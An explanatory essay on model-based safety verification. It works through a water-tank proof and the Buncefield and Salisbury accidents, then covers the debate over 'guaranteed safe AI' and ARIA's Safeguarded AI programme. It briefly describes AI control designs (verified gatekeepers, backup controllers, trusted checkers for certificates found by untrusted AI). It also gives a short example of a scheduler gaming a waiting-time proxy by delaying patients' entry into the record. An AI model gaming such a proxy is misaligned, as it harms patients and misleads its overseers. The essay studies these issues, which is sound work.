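# Where model-based safety verification works and where it does not: from aircraft and software to people, language, infrastructure and organisations

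## What a model-based safety guarantee claims

Model-based safety verification uses mathematics, not testing alone, to show that a system stays out of dangerous states. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, train control, air traffic management and surgical robots, and in 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed it as a route to safe advanced AI.

The method has three parts. A *model* is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings that defines what can happen next; AI safety writers often call it a world model. A *safety specification* is a precise statement, in the model's variables, of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves the specification holds in the model, or bounds the probability that it fails.

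Software researchers used the same arrangement long before the AI proposal. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses separate models for the system, S, and its environment, E, and writes Φ for the property to be proved. The verifier returns yes or no on whether S satisfies Φ in E, and some tools also provide a certificate of the proof. The split matters because E is often harder to model than S. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) warns that in some settings it may be difficult or even impossible to model the environment faithfully and precisely enough.

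### A tank that must not overflow

In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) use the classic example of a water tank. The water is at level x, and the tank overflows if x rises above M. At least once in every interval of length ε, a controller reads x and chooses a net flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining and may not exceed (M − x)/ε. Between decisions, the level changes at the rate f. The tank is a *hybrid system*, one that mixes continuous motion (the water) with discrete decisions (the controller). The specification is that if the level starts at or below M, it never rises above M.

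Put numbers in. If the tank is 10 metres high, the water stands at 7 metres and the controller decides every 10 minutes, there are 3 metres of room, so the level may rise by at most 0.3 metres a minute. Ten minutes later it has reached 10 metres at the very most. In general, after a time t no longer than ε, the level is

x + f·t ≤ x + (M − x)·t/ε ≤ M.

The water is still at or below M at the next decision, so the same argument applies then and at every later decision for as long as the tank runs. Logicians call a property that every step preserves in this way an *inductive invariant*.

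A computer can do the same by looking for a counterexample. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) considers a similar tank with an alarm level and constant inflow and outflow. The method first checks that the water starts below the overflow level. It then uses formulae to describe a case where the water begins below that level and a permitted motion or switch takes it above. If the formulae have no solution, no such case exists, so the water never rises above the overflow level.

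The specification covers little. A tank whose inlet never opens satisfies it, and so does a tank with a hole in the bottom. Somebody has to write separate requirements that the tank be useful and that leaks from it not poison a river.

### The condition in front of the guarantee

The algebra above is correct, and it still gives nobody grounds to say that a particular tank in a particular town will not overflow. What the proof supports is a conditional claim:

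*If the real system behaves only as the model allows, then the specification holds.*

If the model contains probabilities, the second half of the guarantee becomes *then the specification fails with probability at most p* over a stated period, such as an hour of flight or a year of operation. The period has to be stated because p means very little without it.

A model-based safety argument has two premises. The first is that every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the model, and the second is that every behaviour of the model is safe. Together they imply that every behaviour of the real system is safe. The verifier proves only the second premise, while the first is empirical and people have to support it with measurement, inspection and experience. The result is a *guarantee relative to a model*, a proven statement that holds in the real world only as far as the model covers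 what really happens.

The overflow at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, shows what that condition involves. In December 2005 petrol spilled from Tank 912 and the vapour exploded. Nobody had verified the tank against a model like the one above, but the model's assumptions are a useful checklist for reading *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain.

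The model assumes that the controller reads the true level. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August, and the alarms that depended on it stayed silent as the petrol rose. The model also assumes that the controller sets the flow. The depot's supervisors did not control the pipeline that was filling the tank, and shortly before the explosion its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. At the higher rate, 1,000 cubic metres of remaining room would fill in about 67 minutes instead of 109. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves automatically, but it could not, because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position, apparently thinking it was an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

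Nothing here contradicts the tank theorem. Its condition was false, in several places at once.

Critics of program verification have made this point for decades. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented a 1960 false alarm in which an American missile-warning system reported the rising moon as an attack. He also asked whether people could sleep more easily if every automatic launch system had such a proof, and answered no. Ladkin calls this conclusion drastic and traces it to Smith's view that mathematical verification cannot address the relation between a model and the real world. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly complained, in a magazine column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

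Leveson is right about what a proof establishes, but the proof is still useful. Before the tank proof, an engineer had to worry about every possible sequence of flows and decisions. Afterwards, the engineer only has to worry about whether the gauge is accurate, the valve works and the controller acts on time, all of which people can inspect and monitor. Smith's moon example is a harder case, because people can't inspect an assumption they haven't noticed they are making.

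### Probability, nondeterminism and caution

Real valves do not open at exactly the level on the data sheet, and a model has to allow for that. One option is *nondeterminism*, where the modeller lists what may happen without giving probabilities, and a proof must cover every listed possibility. The examples for HSolver, a verification program, include a leaking tank whose level must stay between 5.25 and 8.25. In one version, the valve starts to open as soon as the level falls to 5.55. In the other, it *can* open at 5.55 and *must* open by 5.45, so the proof has to hold for every opening level in that range.

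The alternative is to give a probability distribution for the opening level, perhaps a bell curve around 5.50. The verifier then returns a number, such as the chance that the level leaves its band within a year.

A nondeterministic model needs less evidence than a probabilistic one, because only the end points of each range have to be right. A probability distribution has to be right in its tails, where accidents occur and data are usually lacking. But a nondeterministic model does not distinguish freak coincidences from everyday events, so one absurd combination that the modeller forgot to exclude is enough to make the proof fail. A model can also combine the two approaches, using probabilities for component failures, which leave records, and lists of possible actions without probabilities for operators or attackers.

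*Water level controller* (Bredereke, 2003), an exercise from a course on safety-critical systems, is small enough to solve by hand. It describes a tank whose water level rises by 1 per unit of time while it fills and falls by 2 while it drains. The controller signals the valve to shut at level 10 and to open at level 5, but the valve takes 2 units of time to respond. The water therefore rises to 12 before it starts to fall, and falls to 1 before it starts to rise. The *reachable set*, meaning all the states the system can get into, runs from level 1 to level 12.

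Suppose a modeller forgets the delay. In that model the water never rises above 10, so a verifier will correctly prove that a tank 11 units high does not overflow, but the real tank overflows the first time it fills. A more cautious modeller, unsure how long the delay is, allows for anything up to 3 units of time. In this model the water can reach 13, so the proof fails for a tank 12.5 units high, although the real tank would never overflow.

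The cautious model is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so what is safe in the model is safe in reality. Its imprecision leads to false alarms, and somebody pays for a taller tank than the job needs. The forgetful model looks tighter and more informative, but it is unsound, so its guarantee is worthless for the real tank. It is safer for a modeller to allow too much behaviour than too little, though a model that allows every behaviour cannot be used to prove the tank safe.

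A sound verifier reports success only when the specification holds in the model, but it may fail to find a proof that exists. As Mitsch and colleagues explain, no algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems. A computer can in principle always finish the arithmetic inside such proofs, but in the worst case the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential, so human experts often have to guide the work. Failure to find a proof is therefore not by itself evidence that the system is dangerous.

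### Proof and testing

A test runs a system, or a simulation of it, through some of the things that could happen, whereas a proof covers everything that could happen within the model. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes *model checking* as the most successful automatic form of proof. In model checking, a program checks whether a logical property holds in every possible execution defined by a model. The water tank has infinitely many possible levels and flows, so no set of tests could cover them all, but one line of algebra can.

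Testing can support a claim that the probability of failure is at most p, but no number of passed trials can show that a system will never fail. If 3,000 independent trials pass without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, provided that the trials resemble later use.

Proof does not replace testing, because people can test the real object, including the features that nobody thought to put in a model. But testing can also introduce hazards. Technicians periodically tested the switch on Tank 912, and afterwards they left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into that position.

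### Where the method comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the traditional verification task as M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P. For systems that react to their surroundings, researchers often add a description of the environment to make the assumptions explicit. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, which its developers mathematically checked against a formal specification.

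Control engineering contributed differential equations and the question of where a physical system can drift between corrections. The practice of stating a tolerable probability of failure comes partly from safety certification. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, examines the use of one such technique on fuel tanks. An analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies that by the chance that each layer of protection fails. To use invented numbers, if a gauge fails once in ten years and its backup switch fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows once in a thousand years. That holds only if the two failures are independent and the switch is in working order to begin with.

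*Research Priorities* had already identified a difficulty in applying this to AI. Programmers prove ordinary software correct against a fixed, known model of the machine it runs on, but an AI system, especially a robot, acts in an environment its designers only partly know. The paper suggested that it may be practical to verify that the system acts correctly *given the knowledge it has*, which avoids modelling the real environment.

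*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems, including general-purpose ones, should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The world model is central to these guarantees, which also need a safety specification and a verifier whose proof others can audit. The paper coined the name *guaranteed safe AI* for this family of approaches. Later work has moved towards models that AI systems learn for themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should refine a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can use. This is a research vision based on partial results, such as learned models whose abstraction error researchers can measure.

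### Three scales

The 2024 paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would give if somebody built them successfully.

| Part | Bottom | In between | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 0 to 5 | No explicit model; assumptions about the world sit hidden in training data and code | Level 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No particular model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
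| Safety specification, 0 to 7 | None | Specifications that a machine learns from human judgements or that people write for a particular task | A complete encoding of everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | No quantitative guarantee | Systematic testing and statistical estimates of the risk | A formal proof that the specification holds |

At the top of the model scale, a specification holds in every possible world, so it needs no description of this one. Few statements about physical things hold that widely. The tank's specification does not, because in some possible world a burst main pours water in from above. Level 4, the next level down, consists of models that somebody has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. These models take the cautious modeller's over-approximation as far as it will go.

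A high position on one scale does not make up for a low position on another. For example, if the model is a black-box simulator, even a flawless proof applies only to that simulator.

One system may also mix levels. At a fuel depot, the volume of petrol in a tank follows from what flows in and out, and engineers can time a valve. People's behaviour is harder to model. Each of the eight supervisors at the Buncefield depot used the alarm levels in his or her own way, and they sometimes let the petrol rise past the highest of the gauge's three alarms. A claim about such a site could rest on a strong model of the machinery and a very weak one of its social surroundings, and assigning a single level to the whole site would hide that difference.

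### What to ask of a claim

Anyone who has to judge a claim of verified safety can put these questions to the people who make it:

1. Does anybody understand this domain well enough to model it? Proponents of guaranteed safe AI look for solid science and no dominant chaos, though which domains qualify is in dispute.
2. What does the model leave out, and how did its builders check that it covers the real system under the stated operating conditions?
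3. For software and hardware, what exactly did the verifier prove, and about which version: the design, the program text or the device that runs it?
4. For an aircraft, a train or a medical device, do the equations allow for the delays and sensor errors of the machine as built?
5. How does the model represent the people in the system, and what may they do in it that the designers would rather they did not?
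6. Does the claim depend anywhere on the meaning of open-ended language?
7. Does a guarantee for one component survive when operators connect it to a power grid or some other large network?
8. Which organisational routines, such as maintenance and shift handover, have to work for the assumptions to stay true?
9. Who or what checks those assumptions in operation, what happens when one of them fails, and how much doubt remains about the model itself?

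## Deciding whether a domain suits the method

Before trying to prove a system safe, it makes sense to ask whether its domain can be modelled well enough for the proof to be useful. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, wrote in a reply to its critics that the method works best in domains that have a solid scientific basis and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She considered it a good fit for managing electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, but a worse fit where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out across a large group. She did not think it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

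That is more modest than some of proponents' claims, but "solid" and "dominate" are matters of degree, and someone protecting a particular reservoir or hospital needs something to check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) partly meets that need. It is the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, and it lists criteria for choosing the programme's first applications. A domain should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", or "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". Ideally, the problem is hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". Other criteria concern whether a demonstration would be worthwhile, such as an existing controller to compare with and possible benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds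 a year.

In practice, whether a domain suits the method depends on five things: whether people know the domain's laws and how inaccurate those laws can be, how fast uncertainty grows, whether a computer can finish the proof, whether the harm can be defined in the model's variables, and whether the system can reach a safe state when the guarantee no longer holds.

### Known laws, with measured error

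A safety proof requires a good equation and knowledge of how far reality can deviate from it. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to simulate, so the developers approximated it by adding three springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann rightly uses the case to show that a model can leave out a great deal, but she also notes that nobody has certified a bound on the approximation's error. A model that is sometimes wrong is acceptable for a robot that only has to win most of its games, but not for a surgical robot.

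Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to carry the model's unreliability into the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved a policy safe in the model for n steps. The policy should then stay safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose each step lasts one minute and ε, the chance that the model is wrong in a given step, is one in a thousand. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 94% over an hour and 37% over 1,000 minutes (a little under 17 hours), even though the proof is still correct. These figures are lower bounds, since a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about two in a hundred million. Demonstrating that by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take roughly 300 years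 without a single faulty minute. A safety claim that covers years therefore needs stronger evidence for the model than a good record so far. In practice, the model has to rest on well-established laws with known error.

### How fast uncertainty grows

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Let e₀ be the error in the first measurement and T the time in which errors double. As long as the error remains small, its size after a time t is

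e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/T).

Let L be the tolerance, the largest error at which the prediction is still of use. Setting e(t) equal to L gives the time available:

t = T · log₂(L/e₀).

If errors double every 2 days and the first measurement is accurate to within 1% of the tolerance, the prediction stays within tolerance for t = 2 · log₂(100), or about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the instrument adds only 2 · log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Predicting a whole year would require a starting error of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the tolerance, an accuracy no instrument will ever achieve. If a gauge instead drifts by a fixed amount each day, cutting the drift to a tenth makes the prediction last ten times as long.

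A cautious model of a chaotic system can remain sound, but its reachable set grows until it includes unsafe states, and the proof fails. The practical test is therefore to compare how long uncertainty takes to reach the tolerance with how long the guarantee has to last.

Some chaotic systems still pass, because their specifications do not depend on exactly where the system will be. The Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, are chaotic, yet a few lines of algebra prove that their solutions never leave a certain bounded region once inside it. If every state in that region is acceptable, a system that starts there can be verified without forecasting its path.

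Feedback is the more important exception. Suppose the same system, with errors doubling every 2 days, has a controller that measures the state once a day, again to within 1% of the tolerance, and pushes the system back to its target. Each correction leaves the system off target by at most the measurement error, 1%. By the next day this has grown by a factor of 2^(1/2), to about 1.4%, and the controller corrects it again. The bound holds every day for as long as the controller works, by the same inductive argument used to prove that the water tank would not overflow. If outside disturbances add at most 5% of the tolerance each day, the worst case is still about 6.4%.

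People do something similar when they balance a broomstick on one hand. They can't predict where it will be leaning in a minute, but they can keep it upright if they see it tilt and move quickly enough. The controller likewise needs actuators strong enough to cancel the deviation, and 13 days without observations use up the whole tolerance.

So a domain can suit the method as a control problem even if it doesn't as a forecasting problem. Weather is difficult because forecasters can measure the atmosphere but can't correct its course. Dalrymple still lists climate and weather prediction as a candidate application, a page after the criterion about sensitivity to initial conditions. It may be possible to prove useful things about long-run averages or the odds of a wet summer, but a guarantee about one storm a month ahead would not meet that criterion.

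Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. One of their three replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty. That is right, but a model that represents its uncertainty accurately may be too vague to prove anything with.

Another argument, which is weaker than it looks, is that the AI systems people fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be too. But an agent that watches and corrects can reach a goal without being able to forecast its path, as a person balancing a broomstick does. It also needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover all of them.

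They add that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes these explicit. That's a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the proof will succeed.

### Whether a computer can finish the proof

Mitsch and colleagues warn that no algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems, because a hybrid system can imitate any computer program. A water level of 1/2ⁿ can store a whole number n. Halving the level adds one to the number, doubling it subtracts one, and a level of 1 stands for zero. Marvin Minsky proved that two such counters, with rules for switching between operations, can carry out any program. An algorithm that could always tell whether a hybrid system ever reaches a state marked *finished* could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm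 can do this for every program. In technical terms, reachability for general hybrid systems is *undecidable*.

The result shows that no single method works for every system, but a particular tank or train may still be possible to verify. The trick also depends on storing water levels with unlimited precision, which is impossible with real water. Complete algorithms exist for some restricted families of systems, such as those whose only continuous variables are clocks.

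The more common obstacle is the number of states to check. A crude way to cover a continuous system is to divide each variable's range into 100 pieces and check every combination. Five variables give 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, combinations, which a computer that checks a billion per second can finish in 10 seconds. With ten variables there are 10²⁰ combinations, and the same computer needs more than 3,000 years. Engineers call this *state explosion*, and faster hardware helps little because each extra variable multiplies the work by 100.

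Engineers can get round this by avoiding checking every cell, as they did with the algebra for the water tank. If they can split ten variables into two groups of five, they have 2 × 10¹⁰ cells to check instead of 10²⁰, although they must also prove that each group behaves as the other assumes. They can also look for a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the system moves towards rest. Ammann stresses in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 rewrite of ARIA's thesis, that certificates can be far easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for a certificate, and a small, trusted program can check it.

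A buyer cannot tell from any of this whether a proof will finish. Dalrymple's criterion of "scalability" suggests an easy way to find out. He looks for domains that offer the same problem at several sizes, from almost trivial to game-changing. Someone considering the method for a network of 40 reservoirs could verify two, then four, then eight, and measure how the running time changes.

When no sound bound is available, people may settle for a weaker guarantee. The later revision of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also accepts estimates with only *asymptotic* guarantees, provided their developers use adversarial training. Such an estimate approaches the right answer as computing time grows without limit, but it may still be wrong by an unknown amount when a decision is due. Anyone reading a claim of verified safety therefore needs to know whether it rests on a sound bound or an asymptotic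 estimate.

### Expressing the harm, and having somewhere to retreat

Harm is easy to express for the tank because the model already contains the water level. Engineers can often make harm easy to express elsewhere by specifying safety for a whole system instead of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. "The car does not hit anything" is a statement about positions, which a model can contain, whereas nobody can write down a formula for recognising a pedestrian correctly.

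Problems arise when the model has no variable for the harm itself and somebody substitutes a measurable proxy. A proxy that tracks harm well in normal use may stop tracking it once a capable system starts optimising against it. For example, a hospital scheduler that has to keep recorded waiting times short can do so by delaying patients' entry into the record.

A fallback matters because every guarantee has limits, and a system may reach them while running. A train can usually brake to a halt, but a car on a motorway can't simply switch off its controller, so it needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Dalrymple describes a design in which the main controller may act only if a verifier has shown that the backup could still recover the system afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

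Ammann points out that the proof then has to cover only the next couple of steps, which also makes the chaos test far easier to pass. A model that is useless for predicting 13 days ahead may still be very accurate over the next two seconds. But this works only where recovery is possible, and some actions, such as shipping a product or publishing a document, can't be undone.

### What the critics say

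Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the critiques that Ammann was answering, objects that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

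Ammann accepts that a guarantee concerns a model, but replies that a sound over-approximation is enough. This answers Dickson in principle, but leaves open whether anyone can establish that reality stays inside the approximation. That has to be settled by measurement in each domain.

Dickson also argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model because they involve human bodies and minds. To prove that a chatbot's answers will not mislead anyone, a modeller would have to anticipate who will read them and what those readers will do next. Ammann replies that, in general, a model needs only the layer of detail that matters for the specification. But she agrees with Dickson about chatbots, his clearest example.

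His third objection is that the starting data do not exist. He notes that in 2024 researchers finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete initial data. The tank example supports this, since its proof requires only that the water start at or below the top. But a rough bound on the starting state is useful only while the uncertainty stays smaller than the tolerance, and in a chaotic domain without feedback it may soon grow larger. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety, because the answers also depend on facts that people have to observe.

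Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, has a different complaint. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. In a later comment on Ammann's reply, he says that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but appeal to the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue for its importance. He grants that different people often make these two arguments.

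Ammann comes closest to an answer in the article he was commenting on. She argues that narrow applications would matter a great deal if they secured critical infrastructure, because a rogue AI or a human attacker could then do less damage. She adds that one workflow could produce many narrow applications, which together would have broad coverage, and that certificates rivals can check for themselves would make agreements between them easier.

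This answers the objection for infrastructure, because the claims about feasibility and importance now concern the same closed domains, but it does not answer it everywhere. Ammann also writes that the method is meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anybody would build a sound over-approximation of that. Her own statement of the method's scope suggests that nobody can at present. When somebody promotes the method by pointing to a danger, it is worth checking that the danger arises in the domain where the proof would apply.

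Even a real guarantee rests on a condition, and monitoring a system in operation checks that condition. Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but he overstates his case when he says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

A recurring example in this debate is a machine that makes DNA to order and carries a proof that it will not make anything harmful. Dickson argues that such a proof would need a simulation of an entire human body running for years. Ammann replies that this confuses predicting outcomes with excluding them. To rule out one kind of harm, she says, it is enough to identify something that harm requires and refuse every order that might provide it. She accepts that the machine would then also refuse some medically useful orders.

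Ammann's reasoning is that of a cautious modeller, and it refutes the claim that only a full simulation would do. Whether her over-approximation is sound depends on the specification. For the single kind of harm she discusses, it is sound if the feature it looks for really is indispensable to that harm and the check never misses a case of it. Somebody would have to establish both empirically. However, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets a much wider specification for the same problem, covering pathogens, toxic chemicals and anything else that could damage human health. Ammann's check does not address harms that lack the feature, so it is not a sound over-approximation for the wider specification, however carefully it is built.

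The same paper also mentions a more limited goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That would be easier to prove, but the proof would cover less. The two sides often seem to have different specifications in mind, which partly explains why the debate is heated.

### How ARIA applied its own criteria

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which is an example of a funder having to choose particular domains. In 2024, Dalrymple planned three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that a verifier could check, and applications in the physical world. He hoped the programme would end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, and suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

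ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities he had meant to fund, and ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and put the £18 million into the tools instead.

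ARIA then dropped its planned call for physical applications but let the existing projects run to their scheduled end. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense only if developers might hold back their riskiest systems, and ARIA dropped the call because it concluded that events had disproved that assumption. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

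In the new thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on putting powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will work on making society more resilient. The programme starts with cybersecurity, where she sees urgent need and "unusually strong potential". She points to HACMS, an American defence research programme. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also said that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

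Software does well on most of the five checks. People wrote its rules, so they know them. A program does not drift from its starting state as the atmosphere does, and "no unauthorised message gets through" refers only to things the model contains. A firewall can block any message it can't clear, though this causes problems if the message was an instruction to open a valve. The weak point is the effort of proof, which Ammann notes has historically scaled poorly with system size. Better AI helps most directly with this. However, ARIA's stated reasons for putting software first were speed and urgency. It has not reported that grids or supply chains failed any test, and both remain on its list for later.

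For scientific modelling of climate and weather, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy, Ammann no longer aims at certified autonomy. She writes that the mixed evidence and uncertain causes in these fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The parts of a consistent model do not contradict each other or the evidence that went into them. Consistency is useful because large scientific models are hard to audit, but two consistent climate models can still disagree about rainfall in 2060. Leveson complained that verification could show only consistency, which is now roughly what ARIA hopes to achieve in these fields.

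The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break each system they verify.

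## Building the model and checking that it covers the real system

Even when a domain passes all these checks, the model can still be wrong, because somebody has to choose its equations and numbers. For example, the physics of a train approaching a red signal is simple and undisputed, but the model's result depends heavily on a number that is easy to get wrong.

### A model of a braking train

The specification is that the train must stop before the signal, so the model must include how far the train has travelled and how fast it is going. It can leave out the colour of the carriages. Whether to include the number of carriages is harder to decide, because longer trains generally stop better on slippery rails, where the front wheels improve the grip for those behind.

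The modeller next specifies the dynamics. Suppose the train is travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h) on level track. It keeps that speed for 2 seconds after the driver calls for the brakes, then slows at a rate a, which varies with the load, the brake pads and the rail. If tests have given values between 0.7 and 1.1 m/s², the modeller can let a take any value in that range and change from moment to moment.

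The proof has to cover every way in which a might vary, but one case is enough. Whatever the brakes do within the range, the train loses at least 0.7 m/s every second, so it can never get further than a train that brakes at exactly 0.7 throughout. With v for the speed and τ for the delay, that train needs

v·τ + v²/(2a) = 40 · 2 + 40²/(2 · 0.7) ≈ 80 + 1,143 = 1,223 metres.

If the driver always calls for the brakes at least 1,223 metres before the signal, the train provably stops in time, in the model.

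The last step is to state the *operating conditions*, the circumstances in which the guarantee is meant to hold. Here they are trains of this type, speeds up to 40 m/s, level track, working brakes and a clean rail. The clean rail is easy to forget because the rail was clean in every test.

On a contaminated rail, the deceleration *a* might be only 0.3 m/s². The train then needs 80 + 2,667, or about 2,747 metres, to stop, more than twice as far. The equation and algebra are still correct, but the proof fails because the range assumed for *a* was too narrow.

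### The collision at Salisbury

Something very similar happened in England on the evening of 31 October 2021. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch describes it in *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023). The driver of a train from London was travelling at 86 mph (about 38 m/s) when he or she braked for a red signal 1,560 metres ahead. In normal conditions, full braking would have stopped the train in 600 to 700 metres. Instead it passed the signal and hit the side of another train at about 52 mph, 1,760 metres after the driver first braked. Fourteen people needed hospital treatment.

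Those figures give an average deceleration of

(38.4² − 23.2²)/(2 · 1,760) ≈ 0.27 m/s²,

slightly worse than the 0.3 in the example. At that rate the train would have needed about 2.8 kilometres to stop. Passing wheels had crushed fallen leaves onto the rail, and drizzle had wetted the layer a few minutes earlier.

Late braking, as well as the slippery rail, caused the collision. That evening the driver began to brake a kilometre beyond the bridge where he usually began. RAIB concluded that braking at the bridge would probably have prevented the collision, even on that rail.

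Nobody had tried to prove this junction safe with a model like the one above, but Network Rail, which owns the track, had a software tool that estimated the risk of trains overrunning each signal. The tool assumed good grip, then applied the same multiplier for autumn conditions to every signal, however many leaves fell there. Only signals with high scores went to a workshop, where people would consider uneven signal spacing, downhill approaches and known slippery places. All three were present at Salisbury, but the signal's score was too low for a workshop, so the people who might have noticed what the tool left out did not meet.

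Leaves on the line were a foreseeable hazard. In a statement accompanying RAIB's *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire, 31 October 2021* (2023), the Chief Inspector called the risks "very real and long known".

### Testing the model against measurements

*Conformance testing* checks whether a model covers the real system. Engineers run the system and record what it does. They then compute the model's reachable set from the same starting state and commands, and check whether every recorded point lies inside it, allowing for measurement error. If even one point lies outside and the instruments are sound, the model does not cover the system.

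The Salisbury train's data recorder provides a test of the model with the narrow range. The driver called for full braking at 18:42:08, when the train was doing at most 86 mph. By 18:42:24, after the 2-second delay and 14 seconds of braking at 0.7 m/s² or more, it should have slowed by at least 22 mph, to 64 mph or less. Allowing for the downhill slope raises that limit to about 66 mph, but the recorder showed 77 mph. The train had therefore left the reachable set at least half a minute before the collision.

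The recorder calculates the train's speed from the rotation of one pair of wheels. When those wheels slide, they turn more slowly than the train is moving, so a sliding train can look like one with good brakes. This makes the recorder least reliable in the case the test is meant to find.

In this case, the times at which the train passed two signals provide a second check. It passed the first at 18:42:24 and the next, about 780 metres further on, 25 seconds later. Its average speed was therefore about 70 mph, while the model allowed no more than 66 mph even at the start of that period, so the model's range was too narrow whatever the wheels were doing.

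One failed test is enough to reject a range, but it is much harder to judge how much a pass shows. Two trains had stopped at the same signal about two hours before the accident, while the rail was still dry. One was the same length as the train that crashed, and it braked from 84 mph and stopped 25 metres short. In December 2022, the train operator repeated the approach in light rain with a train of the same type, braking from similar speeds and places. That train also stopped, but nobody reported leaf contamination on the rail that day.

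Trains stopped on dry, leafy rails, and a train stopped in light rain on a rail with no reported contamination. The accident happened on a rail with both leaves and water. Testing each hazard separately would have missed this combination, and testing every combination is impractical because their number, like the number of states, grows too fast.

The earlier stops did contain a warning, because the system that releases the brakes when wheels slide had been active on both trains, and more so on the second. A record of only whether the trains stopped would have missed this. It is better to record how close each run came to the edge of the reachable set, as well as whether it stayed inside.

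A passed test shows only that the model covered the system's behaviour at the moments measured during the test runs. The model may not cover other weather, older brakes or a later version of the software. Repeating the test in the same conditions strengthens the evidence about those conditions but does not extend it to new ones.

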